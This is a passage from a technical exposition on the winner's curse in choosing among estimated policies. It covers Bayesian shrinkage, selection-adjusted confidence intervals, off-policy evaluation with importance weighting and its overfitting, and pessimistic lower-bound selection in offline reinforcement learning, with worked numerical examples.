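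Selecting a policy does not bias its posterior mean, because the posterior mean already depends on all the data. A policy's posterior mean is its average true value across all the cases in which the analyst would see exactly these data. The same policy is chosen in all those cases, so the chosen policy's average true value across them is its posterior mean. This holds for any number of policies and any rule that uses the data to choose one.

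The guarantee holds only on average over true values that follow the prior. Smith and Winkler's theorem and the uniform guarantee require no assumption about where the true values come from. The table shows the results for the ten options when the analyst still halves the estimates but the actual variances differ from the assumed ones.

| Actual prior variance | Actual error variance | Halved top estimate | Winner's true value | Remaining overestimate |
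|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0 (all options equal) | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.72 | 2.75 | −1.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.72 | 0.69 | 1.03 |

The shape of the error distribution also matters. Suppose one estimate in 100 comes from a blunder and has an error with a standard deviation of 100. An estimate of 10 is then almost certainly a blunder, and the correct posterior mean is about 0.001, whereas the simple formula gives 5.

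Systematic error is even harder to correct, because the analyst usually estimates σ² from the scatter in the results. If a reward model consistently overrates one kind of answer, that error produces no scatter, so the analyst will set σ² too low and the formula will barely correct the score.

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the distributions. Empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the options themselves. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a version that uses the average of all the estimates as m and infers τ² from how much more the estimates vary than their errors would explain. The inferred τ² is unreliable when there are few options, and the method can also underrate an option that really is far better than the rest.

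In *Inference on Winners* (2018; final version 2024), Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey tested empirical Bayes using estimates of how well children from each American census tract do as adults. In simulations for the 50 largest commuting zones, they treated these estimates as the truth, added noise, and selected the third of tracts that then looked best. They wanted to estimate how far the selected tracts exceeded the average for their zone.

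Ordinary 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. Empirical Bayes intervals contained it less than 1% of the time in some zones and more than 90% in others, because the true values did not follow the normal prior. Even so, the empirical Bayes estimates typically had the smallest median error of the methods compared. Shrinkage can therefore give good estimates even when its intervals are unreliable.

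### Overstated values and wrong choices

Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, which is different from a bad decision. In the ten-option example, the best option has an average true value of 1.54 and the chosen one 1.09, so the average regret is 0.45. Halving all the estimates leaves their order unchanged, so the analyst picks the same option and has the same regret, but no longer expects too much.

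Shrinkage can change which option is chosen when the estimates have different error variances. With a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of one, an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.0, and an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 9 shrinks to 0.3. The first option is therefore the better choice, even though its original estimate is lower. If the prior and the error model are right, picking the option with the highest posterior mean maximizes the expected true value given the data.

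Berman and colleagues relate the two problems by an identity:

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) = [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π*) ] + [ J(π*) − J(π̂) ].

The left side is the overestimate, and the last bracket is the regret. In the ten-option example the averages are 1.09 = 0.64 + 0.45. The middle term averages at least zero when the estimates are unbiased, by the second step of the proof above, so the average regret cannot exceed the average overestimate. The average regret can be much smaller, and it was zero for the 1,000 equally good policies.

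A correction that improves the estimate can make the choice worse. For example, holding out half the data removes the bias from the chosen option's estimate, but makes the estimates used to choose it noisier. In the ten-option example, halving the data doubles the error variance to two. The chosen option's average true value falls from 1.09 to 0.89, and the average regret rises from 0.45 to 0.65.

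In Berman and colleagues' simulations of experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, choosing by the uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret, because that method uses all the data to choose. Cross-fitting chooses a treatment on each half of the data, evaluates it on the other half and averages the two results. It gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value when the treatments were similar, but uncorrected averages gave the best estimate when the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes.

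### Confidence intervals for the winner

A confidence interval for the winner can be valid without a prior if it accounts for the selection. The simplest way is to give the winner's estimate a uniform radius, which produces what Andrews and colleagues call a projection interval. With independent normal errors, a 95% projection interval for ten options extends 2.80 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for a single option. The projection interval is wider than necessary when one option is clearly best, because selection then hardly distorts the estimate.

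Their conditional method adjusts for how close the contest was. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The method looks for the true value that would put the observed estimate at the median of this truncated distribution. For a winning estimate of 3 with a standard error of one, the results are:

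| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.69 |
| 2.5 | 1.93 |
| 2.9 | −3.84 |

A narrow win leads to an extreme correction. If an option's true value is far below the cutoff, we would expect any estimate that clears the cutoff to land just above it. An estimate just above the cutoff therefore suggests a low true value but gives little information about how low, so the interval can be enormous, and its expected length is infinite.

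Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid. It starts with a 99.5% projection interval, then applies the conditional method on the assumption that the true value is inside that interval, with a small adjustment to keep overall coverage at 95% or more. The hybrid interval is never longer than the projection interval it starts from. When one option is far ahead, the hybrid extends at most about 2.00 standard errors either way, compared with the usual 1.96.

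They applied these methods to an experiment in which a charity sent fundraising letters to 50,083 previous donors. The charity tested 36 versions of an offer to match donations against a control letter with no offer. The best version raised an average of $1.52 per person, with an ordinary 95% interval of $0.83 to $2.20. The conditional estimate was −$7.49, which is impossible for a donation. The hybrid estimate was $0.20, with an interval of $0.19 to $1.47. That interval includes $0.81, the average for the control letter.

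In simulations based on the same data, the uncorrected estimate was too high practically every time, with a median error of $0.61. The hybrid estimate removed most of this bias, with a median error of −$0.18. Some bias remained because only about 20 people per version gave anything, which makes the normal approximation poor. The correction did not bring the typical estimate closer to the truth. Ignoring direction, the typical error was $0.61 without correction and $0.64 with the hybrid.

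The hybrid interval's 95% coverage is an average over all the options that might have won. An option that is really much worse than the others can win only through a large error, so in the rare cases when it does, the hybrid interval will usually miss its true value. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives the example of a drug that someone wants to assess because it won a clinical trial. That person needs a guarantee that holds given that this particular drug won. The conditional method provides one, but the hybrid method does not. A uniform guarantee does not either, because the 5% of datasets on which it fails may include most of those on which a bad policy wins.

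The conditional and hybrid methods also require approximately normal errors with known correlations. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, remove that requirement with the zoom correction. It needs only a limit on how likely each estimate is to miss by a given amount, and it works however the errors depend on one another.

The zoom correction applies the union bound mainly to the options that had a realistic chance of winning. For each possible set of true values, it allows every estimate to miss by a radius r, or by half the option's distance from the best option if that is larger. An option far below the best cannot win unless one of their two estimates misses by more than allowed. Because the distant option's allowance is wide, it adds almost nothing to the total chance of failure, which is capped at 5%. The method picks the smallest r that keeps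 the total within that cap, finds the sets of true values compatible with the data, and reports the range of the winner's true value across those sets.

Suppose 1,000 policies are each tried 1,000 times. Ten succeed at rates close to 0.9 and the rest at 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, the radius is 0.043 for a single policy chosen in advance and 0.073 for all 1,000 at once. The zoom correction gives about 0.055, the same as for ten policies. If all 1,000 estimates were close together, it would give 0.073.

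Zrnic and Fithian also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Each vote affects two models' scores, so the scores depend on each other in complicated ways. At the 90% level, a union bound over all the models left nine candidates for the highest true win rate, while the zoom correction left six. For the highest Bradley–Terry score, the union bound left two candidates and the zoom correction left one. Both measures reflect users' preferences, which may differ from what is correct.

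Zrnic and Fithian found that the hybrid usually gives the shortest intervals when the errors are close to normal and their correlations are known. It loses some of this advantage when there are many clearly inferior options, because its initial projection interval has to allow for all of them. They suggest starting the hybrid from a zoom interval instead.

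## Theorems on evaluating policies from logged data

In most of the examples so far, each policy had its own trials. With logged data, the analyst has to evaluate a new policy from records that a single reference policy produced. Each record consists of a situation x, the action a that the reference policy took, and the reward r that followed.

### Reweighting the records

Importance weighting, also known as inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often than the reference policy did. With n records, the estimate is

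Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_ref(aᵢ|xᵢ).

Suppose the reference policy picks uniformly among 10 actions and the new policy always takes action 3. About a tenth of the records show action 3. Each of those records gets a weight of 10, and the rest get zero.

The estimate is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance because the reference policy's probabilities cancel. In any situation x, the average of the weighted reward over the reference policy's choices is

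Σₐ π_ref(a|x) × [ π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ] × r(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) r(x, a),

which is the new policy's expected reward. This works only if the reference policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, and if the analyst knows those chances.

The drawback is high variance, which grows quickly when a policy makes several decisions in a row. The weight for a sequence of H decisions is the product of H ratios. If no single ratio exceeds C, the weight can reach C^H. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the resulting error for one policy as at most of order

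V √( C^H ln(1/δ) / n ),

where V is the largest possible total reward. With 10 equally likely logged actions, weights go up to 10 for one step and 100,000 for five. By this bound, the five-step problem needs 10,000 times as much data for the same accuracy.

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 five-step episodes from that reference policy and wants to evaluate a deterministic policy. Each episode has a one in 100,000 chance of matching the policy's choices at all five steps. The chance that no episode matches is 90%, and the estimate is then zero. If exactly one matches and its total reward is 1, the estimate is 10. These estimates average to the true value over many datasets, but a single estimate is nearly useless.

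Importance weighting works better for single decisions, and Jiang and Xie note that companies use it in that setting. These companies often have their systems choose a small share of actions at random so that the logs are suitable for importance weighting. The method also works for long sequences if the new policy stays close to the reference policy. If each ratio is at most 1 + 1/H, the product of all H ratios stays below 2.72 for any H.

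An alternative is the direct method, which fits a model r̂(x, a) of the reward and averages its predictions over the new policy's actions. It avoids large weights, but the estimate is biased wherever the model is wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods by using the model's prediction as a baseline and the weighted records to correct it:

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ ( rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) ) ],

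where r̂(xᵢ, π) is the predicted reward averaged over the new policy's actions. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, analyze what happens when both the reward model and the assumed action probabilities are wrong. The bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it disappears if either is zero. If the model predicts rewards 0.1 too high and the true action probabilities are 90% of the assumed ones, the bias is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The analysis assumes that the policy is fixed and that the reward model comes from separate data.

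### A policy that repeats the log

Choosing the policy after seeing the records can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 records, no situation occurs twice, and the reference policy chose uniformly among 10 actions. Every reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the action, so every policy has a true value of 0.5. For a deterministic policy fixed in advance, the importance-weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.07.

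Now suppose the search can return any rule for choosing actions, including the policy that repeats the logged action in each of the 1,000 situations. That policy's weights are all 10, so its estimated value is 10 times the average logged reward, or about 5, although the maximum possible value is 1.

The per-policy guarantee still holds, because a policy fixed in advance would match only about 100 of the 1,000 logged actions. The repeating policy matches all of them because the search built it from the log. The problem comes from selecting a policy from a class flexible enough to fit every record. It does not come from poor coverage, since the reference policy gave every action the same chance.

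Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this propensity overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a policy scores well by matching chance patterns in the rewards. With propensity overfitting, it can also score well by raising the weights, whatever the rewards were. They suggest checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 for a policy fixed in advance but is 10 for the repeating policy.

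Recoding the rewards changes which policy the search selects. If failure counts as −1 and success as 0, every true value falls by 1, to −0.5. The repeating policy's estimate falls to about −5, while a policy that avoids every logged action has only zero weights and so scores 0, the highest possible score. The search now selects policies of this second kind, about which the log contains no information.

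Swaminathan and Joachims recommend dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This self-normalized estimate is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as data accumulate. It always stays within the range of the observed rewards, and adding a constant to the rewards shifts it by the same constant. They found that a learning method based on the self-normalized estimate consistently outperformed one based on the usual estimate.

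Self-normalization gives the repeating policy the correct score of 0.5. But the search can choose a policy that repeats only the rewarded actions and takes a different action wherever the reward was 0. The table compares the estimates for both policies, ignoring chance variation in the share of rewarded records. For the doubly robust estimate, it assumes that the reward model and action probabilities are exactly right.

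| Policy built from the log | Importance weighting | Self-normalized | Doubly robust | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every logged action | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeats only rewarded actions | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

Doubly robust estimation fails in the second row even though both of its models are perfect. Each rewarded record contributes 0.5 + 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5.5, each unrewarded record contributes 0.5, and the average is 3.

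According to *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), self-normalization can also introduce a weakness when a policy can move outside the range of actions that the reference policy tried. The average weight then falls below 1, and dividing by this smaller number can raise the estimate. A search for the highest estimate can therefore favor policies that move away from the data.

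### A variance penalty for the whole class

*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposes a remedy based on a bound that holds for all policies in the class at once. It first limits each weight to a maximum of M. With rewards between 0 and 1, let uᵢ = rᵢ × min(M, wᵢ), let Ĵ_M(π) be the average of these terms, and let V(π) now stand for their sample variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class satisfies

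J(π) ≥ Ĵ_M(π) − √( 18 V(π) Q / n ) − 15 M Q / (n − 1).

Q is ln(10N/δ), where N is a covering number that measures the size of the class. Limiting the weights biases the estimate downward, because the rewards are never negative. The bound therefore controls overestimates, the errors that can lead a search to choose a poor policy.

The variance term makes the bound looser for policies that depart further from the reference policy. With 1,000 policies, 100,000 records, M = 10, a failure probability of 5% and the same coin-toss rewards, the bound lies 0.04 below the estimate for the reference policy, where every weight is 1 and the variance is 0.25. For a deterministic policy fixed in advance, the variance is 4.75 and the bound lies 0.12 below the estimate.

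The bound is uninformative when the search is unlimited. If the class contains every deterministic policy and situations never repeat, ln N grows in proportion to the number of records, so more data do not tighten the bound. For the repeating policy, whose estimate is 5, the lower bound is below −200, which is true but gives no information about the policy's value.

For training, Swaminathan and Joachims use a simpler objective, which is to find the policy with the highest value of

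Ĵ_M(π) − λ √( V(π) / n ).

Held-out records are used to choose λ and M. The objective leaves out the last term of the bound, which is the same for every policy in the class. This is reasonable for comparing policies, but the result is no longer a valid lower bound. If every reward in the log were 1, the repeating policy would have uᵢ = 10 on every record, so its variance would be zero and its penalized score would be 10. The class therefore still needs to be limited, even with the variance penalty.

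In experiments, Swaminathan and Joachims converted four datasets with correct labels into logs of a reference policy's guesses. Each log recorded only how many labels a guess got wrong. On all four datasets, the variance penalty gave significantly better policies than importance weighting with limited weights but without the penalty. It reduced errors by 0.3% to 22% with one optimizer and by 2% to 25% with another. On the dataset with the largest gain under the first optimizer, the reference policy made 3.4 errors per example, importance weighting made 2.8, and the penalized method made 2.2, compared with 1.2 for a model trained directly on the correct labels.

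A variance penalty also can't supply information about actions that the reference policy never took. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that, without this information, learning fails on some problems even with unlimited data.

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, replace the size of the class with a measure of how far the chosen policy has moved. They treat a policy as a probability distribution over deterministic decision rules. Before seeing the log, the analyst fixes a starting distribution, called the prior, which can be based on the reference policy. Let D be the KL divergence of the chosen distribution from the prior. To keep weights from becoming too large, the method replaces any logged action probability below τ with τ. With rewards between 0 and 1, all policies then satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

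J(π) ≥ Ĵ_τ(π) − √( 2 (1/τ − Ĵ_τ(π)) K / (τ(n−1)) ) − 2K / (τ(n−1)), where K = D + ln(n/δ).

With 100,000 records, τ = 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 and a failure probability of 5%, the bound is 0.17 below the estimate for D = 0, 0.22 below for D = 10 and 0.49 below for D = 100. The policy class can be infinite, but memorizing the log makes D so large that the bound is useless. If the prior picks uniformly among ten actions in each situation, a policy that fixes the action in n situations has D = n ln 10.

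In their experiments, London and Sandler penalized the distance between a policy's parameters and those of the reference policy. This penalty was competitive with the variance penalty and easier to compute.

### The cost of evaluating every policy at once

Importance weighting treats each sequence of actions as a separate case. When the same states recur, an analyst can instead learn what happens in each state and combine the results. Jiang and Xie give the example of a system with one state and two actions, which the reference policy takes equally often. Over 20 steps the importance weights can exceed a million, although the analyst only needs the average reward of each action.

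Yin and colleagues work out how many episodes this approach needs. Their setting has S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so a policy's value lies between 0 and H. The effects of an action may change from one step to the next.

Their estimator builds a model of the system from n episodes and then uses the model to calculate each policy's value:

1. For each step, state and action, it records the average reward and how often each next state followed.
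2. Starting from the observed mix of initial states, it uses those frequencies to calculate how often the policy would reach each state and take each action at every later step.
3. It multiplies these frequencies by the average rewards and adds up the results.

One fitted model can score every policy, so the analyst does not have to divide the data between policies or stages of the search.

The proofs show why a guarantee for a fixed policy is not enough for learning. The model's error at each step depends on the errors in its estimated transition frequencies, each multiplied by the value of the next state. For a policy fixed in advance, those values are constants and the frequency errors tend to cancel. But a search over policies can choose one that does well in the states whose probability the model overestimates. The state values then depend on the frequency errors, which may add up instead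 of canceling.

The number of episodes also depends on d_m, the smallest probability that the reference policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there at a given step. The reference policy must have some chance of reaching every state that some policy can reach. If all states are reachable and the log includes every action, d_m is at most 1/(SA).

The table gives the order of the number of episodes needed for an error of at most ε, omitting constants and logarithms. The example has 10 steps, 100 states and 10 actions. It uses the most favorable d_m, 0.001, and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible value.

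| Policies covered by the guarantee | Episodes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | H² / (d_m ε²) | 100,000 |
| Policies near the empirical optimum | H³ / (d_m ε²) | 1 million |
| All deterministic policies | H³S / (d_m ε²) | 100 million |
| All policies, including random ones | H⁴S / (d_m ε²) | 1 billion |

The figure for all deterministic policies comes from the union bound. There are A^(HS) such policies, because each one specifies an action for every state at every step. The logarithm of that number is HS ln A, so covering all the policies multiplies the requirement for a single policy by about HS, which is 1,000 in the example.

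A search needs accurate estimates for only some of those policies. The empirical optimum is the policy with the highest estimated value, and a policy counts as near it if their estimated values differ by at most √H/S from every state at every step. For these policies, making the guarantee uniform adds only a factor of H. The proof relies on the model estimating each step separately. The best estimated value from step h + 1 onward depends only on data from those later steps, so it is independent of the errors in the transition frequencies at step h. Policies near the optimum have similar state values, which limits their errors too.

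Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. On the hardest problems with a given d_m, any method needs on the order of H³/(d_m ε²) episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. The guarantee near the empirical optimum can therefore be improved only by constant and logarithmic factors. Uniform evaluation of all deterministic policies needs at least as many episodes, because it would also identify a good policy.

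That left open whether the extra factor of S for covering all policies was necessary. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin and Wang, 2021) shows that it is necessary for any method that evaluates policies through a fitted model of the transitions. In systems whose behavior doesn't change from step to step, covering every policy takes at least on the order of H²S/(d_m ε²) episodes, while H²/(d_m ε²) is enough for policies near the empirical optimum.

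A two-step example illustrates the proof. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, and the log contains 1,000 such transitions. In each state, the policy can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0. If a policy fixed in advance takes the good action in half the states, its true value is 0.5, and the model's estimate is typically off by about 0.013. If a policy instead takes the good action only in states whose frequency the model overestimates, the errors all add up, and the model overestimates its value by about 0.126. This error is about 10 times as large, and 10 is the square root of the number of states.

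However, the search cannot select the badly overrated policy. That policy takes a worthless action in many states, so its estimate is far below 1, while a policy that takes the good action everywhere has an estimate and a true value of 1. The evaluator can therefore make large errors on some policies without making them on any policy whose estimate is close to the highest.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the analyst searches, so they can use any planning algorithm and stop it early. If the search stops at a policy that is near the empirical optimum and has an estimated value within ε_opt of the highest, the policy's regret is at most of order √(H³/(d_m n)) + ε_opt, again leaving out logarithms. The fitted model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, and many possible transitions may never appear in the data.

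Yin and colleagues ran a simulation with two states, two actions and 2,048 episodes to check the effect of the number of steps, H. The error for a fixed policy grew in proportion to H, and the regret of the policy with the highest estimate grew in proportion to H^1.5, which matches the theory. They measured regret because there were too many policies to find the largest error directly.

### Coverage when there are too many states to count

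These results are of little use when there are very many states, because 1/d_m is at least SA. Methods for large problems use a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state and action. The analyst chooses it from a class F, such as the functions that a neural network can represent. The accuracy of these methods then depends mainly on how well the data cover the policy under evaluation.

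Jiang and Xie define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

Here d^π(s, a) is the share of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and d^D(s, a) is the share of the data with that state and action. The coefficient is 1 if the data have the same distribution as the policy's behavior, and infinite if the policy does something that never appears in the data. In the example with one state and two equally likely actions, C_π is at most 2 for any number of steps.

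The coefficient converts an error measured on the data into an error in a policy's value. A value function should be consistent with itself, so that the prediction for one step equals the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next. Let b(s, a) be the amount by which a candidate function violates this condition, known as the Bellman error. If γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward, then

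|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| = |average of b under π| / (1 − γ) ≤ √( C_π × average of b² on the data ) / (1 − γ).

The inequality holds because no state and action is more than C_π times as common under the policy as in the data.

The same reasoning applies, without the factor of 1/(1 − γ), to a reward model that scores single responses. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a particular wrong answer once in 10,000 responses and the reward model overrates it by 1, so the mean squared error is 0.0001. For a policy that always gives that answer, C_π is 10,000, so the bound on the error is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which equals the actual overestimate.

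Good coverage is not always enough to evaluate even a single fixed policy. A common way to fit a value function is to update it repeatedly, using its current predictions for the next step to set the targets. Jiang and Xie describe a 1996 result in which this procedure diverges despite unlimited data and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. They rule this out by assuming that one update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Enlarging the class can break this condition, so a more flexible evaluator is not necessarily safer.

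With that assumption, Jiang and Xie prove a guarantee for the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. With high probability, its regret relative to any comparator policy in Π is at most of order

[ V / (1 − γ) ] × √( (max over π in Π of C_π) × ln( |F||Π| / δ ) / n ),

where V is again the largest possible total reward and n is the number of recorded steps.

The number of policies comes from the union bound and appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 1,000 policies to a million adds only 6.9 to the logarithm. The largest coverage coefficient in the class is outside the logarithm, and adding a single policy with 100 times the previous maximum of C_π makes the bound 10 times as large. If any policy in the class has an infinite coefficient, the guarantee disappears, even if that policy is bad, because the evaluator might overrate it.

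The requirement that the data cover all policies in this way is called all-policy coverage. In some problems, no dataset of reasonable size can meet it. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which each of A actions leads to a different new state. After H steps there are A^H paths, and each one corresponds to a deterministic policy. The data's probabilities for the last steps of these paths add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/A^H. The policy that follows that path reaches its last step with probability 1, so the policy's coefficient is at least A^H.

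With 10 actions and five steps, this is 100,000, the same as the largest importance weight. Tracking states does not help because each state can be reached in only one way. Generating text one token at a time produces such a tree if the state is the whole text so far.

All-policy coverage is more realistic when many actions have related effects. In a low-rank system, d numerical features of the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Jiang and Xie report that such a system has some data distribution that keeps every policy's coverage coefficient at or below A × d, where A is the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. With 10 actions and 20 features, the limit is 200.

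The coefficient can also overstate the problem when the value functions have a simple form. If they are linear in known features, the data only need to cover the direction of the policy's average features, even if some of the policy's states and actions are missing from the data. The evaluator extrapolates to the missing ones, so the guarantee depends on the value functions being linear in those features.

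Even if a favorable data distribution exists, the log may not have come from it, and an analyst working with old records cannot change how the reference policy behaved. But the analyst can change the selection rule. Choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound can mean that the data only has to cover a single comparator policy.

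## Optimizing a lower bound instead of an estimate

A lower confidence bound, L(π), is an estimate minus an allowance for its uncertainty. Pessimism means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the one with the highest estimate.

### The proof

Assume that L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy in the class, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound, and let π_c be any comparator policy in the class. Then

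J(π_c) − J(π̂)

≤ J(π_c) − L(π̂), because the bound is valid for π̂,

≤ J(π_c) − L(π_c), because no policy has a higher bound than π̂.

Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the bound underestimates the comparator's value. The largest overestimate in the class, which appeared in Buckman and colleagues' inequality, is no longer needed because a valid lower bound never overestimates a policy's value.

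The lower bound must still be valid for every policy, because the optimizer might select any of them, but it has to be tight only for the comparator. If values lie between 0 and 1, a policy that the data barely cover can have a lower bound of 0. That bound is valid, and its looseness doesn't weaken the guarantee unless the policy is the comparator. Two-sided accuracy for the same policy would require data about it.

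A lower bound can also be valid but useless. Buckman and colleagues give the example of subtracting a large constant from every estimate. The ranking stays the same, so the search picks the same overrated policy, and the bound underestimates the comparator by that much more. To be useful, the bound has to subtract more for policies on which the data are less informative.

### One well-tested option among a thousand poorly tested ones

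Suppose one option has a true success rate of 0.7 and succeeded in 7,000 of 10,000 trials. Another 1,000 options each have a true success rate of 0.5 and were tried five times. The chance of five successes in five trials is 1 in 32, so about 31 of these options have an estimate of 1.0. Choosing the highest estimate practically always selects one of them, which gives a regret of 0.2.

Subtracting √( ln(1,001/0.05) / (2n) ) from each estimate, where n is the option's number of trials, gives lower bounds that hold for all 1,001 options at once with 95% probability.

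| Option | Trials | Estimate | Allowance | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested | 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.022 | 0.678 | 0.7 |
| Perfect scorer | 5 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The well-tested option wins with a lower bound of about 0.68. The proof limits the regret to 0.022, and the actual regret is zero.

The allowance has to account for the number of options. Suppose each of the 1,000 options had 10 trials, and the analyst calculated an exact 95% lower limit for each option separately. Ten successes in ten trials give a limit of 0.74, while the well-tested option's limit is 0.69. There is a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 options has a perfect score, in which case the analyst picks a bad option despite using lower limits. Dividing the 5% error probability among all the options reduces the limit for a perfect score to 0.37, so the analyst picks the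 well-tested option again.

Pessimism can also miss a better option. If one of the options with five trials had a true success rate of 0.9, its lower bound still could not exceed 0.005, so the search would never choose it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data even if the true value there is high.

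### Coverage of a single policy

For logged data with many states, the guarantee for the policy with the highest estimate depended on the largest coverage coefficient in the class. Pessimism replaces that coefficient with the comparator's, C_π for π = π_c.

The obvious way to get there is to subtract from each policy's estimate an error bound based on its coverage coefficient. But Jiang and Xie point out that the analyst usually can't calculate this coefficient, because it depends on how often the policy would reach each state, and that depends on the unknown behavior of the system. They describe a construction that avoids the problem by keeping every value function that is compatible with the data:

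1. For a given policy π, take each value function f in the class F and measure its squared error in predicting the immediate reward plus the discounted value that f itself assigns to the next state under π. Subtract the smallest squared error that any function in F achieves on the same target, which removes the noise that no function could predict.
2. Keep every function whose result is at most a threshold ε₀, of order V² ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n. With high probability, this keeps the true value function of every policy. The functions that remain are called the version space.
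3. Set L(π) to the lowest value that any remaining function gives the policy.

The bound is valid because the true value function is among those that remain. It is automatically tighter for policies whose actions have more data in the log. Suppose the log contains many trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.7, and none of action B. Functions that give A a value of 0.7 and B any value from 0 to 1 all fit equally well. The lower bound is about 0.7 for always taking A, 0 for always taking B and 0.35 for choosing between them with a coin toss.

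For a policy that the data cover, all the remaining functions give similar values. Jiang and Xie show that

J(π) − L(π) ≤ √( 2 C_π ε₀ ) / (1 − γ).

This analysis uses the coverage coefficient, but the procedure does not. Together with the proof above, this inequality gives a regret bound of the same form as the bound for choosing the policy with the highest estimate, except that the comparator's coefficient replaces the largest coefficient in the class.

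In the tree with 10 actions and five steps, the largest coefficient in the class was at least 100,000. If the comparator is the reference policy, its coefficient is 1, so the new bound is at least 316 times smaller. The logarithm still includes the size of the policy class, because the lower bounds must hold for all policies at once.

F must contain the true value function of every policy. Only the comparator needs the stronger condition that updating any function in F gives another function in F, which makes the comparator's lower bound tight. If F lacks a policy's true value function, the lower bound for that policy can be too high, and the search may select that policy. Pessimism therefore handles missing data well, but it doesn't correct an evaluator whose form is wrong.

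The guarantee is also only as good as the policies the data cover. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to this theory, describes the goal under single-policy coverage as matching the policy that produced the data, instead of approaching the best possible policy. Jiang and Xie's version is somewhat broader, since the comparator can be any covered policy, including one better than the reference policy.

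### How close pessimism comes to the best possible rule

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows how regret depends on the data's coverage of the best policy alone, measured by a coefficient C*. With only one situation, C* is one divided by the best action's share of the data.

They first show that choosing the action with the highest estimate can fail even when the best action makes up most of the log, again because a rarely tried action can have a lucky result. For any dataset of at least 500 records, they prove that there is a problem where C* is at most 1.1, so the best action makes up at least 91% of the data, yet the expected regret is close to 0.3.

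Their pessimistic rule subtracts √( ln(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ) from the average reward of each action, where |A| is the number of actions and N(a) is the number of records of action a. If the total number of records N is at least 8 C* ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

regret ≤ 2 √( C* ln(2|A|/δ) / N ).

With 100,000 records, 1,000 actions and an overall failure probability of 5%, this is 0.022 for C* = 1.1 and 0.21 for C* = 100. Apart from the logarithm, the regret scales as √(C*/N). For C* of 2 or more, no rule can guarantee a faster rate.

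When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data. An analyst who knows this can ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent action, which is a simple form of imitation. The expected regret then shrinks exponentially with the number of records. For C* = 1.5 and 100 records, it is at most 0.003, while √(C*/N) is 0.12. Imitation does better here because it uses the fact that C* is below 2, which the lower bound does not. It fails completely when C* is above 2.

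Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no single setting of the allowance is best in both ranges. The pessimistic rule picks the most frequent action when the allowance is very large and the action with the highest estimate when it is very small. For the rule to match imitation at C* = 1.5, the allowance would have to grow so quickly with N that the rule would lose its √(1/N) rate at C* = 6.

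This weakness is specific to problems with a single situation. With S situations, where S is at least 2, their pessimistic rule has an expected regret of order

√( S(C* − 1) / N ) + S/N,

up to logarithms, and no rule can do better for any C*. With 100 situations and 100,000 records, this is 0.001 when C* = 1 and about 0.033 when C* = 2. The rule therefore gets the fast rate of imitation on data from an expert without the analyst having to know that an expert produced them. For problems with several steps, the authors prove a nearly matching result and conjecture that pessimism is optimal there too.

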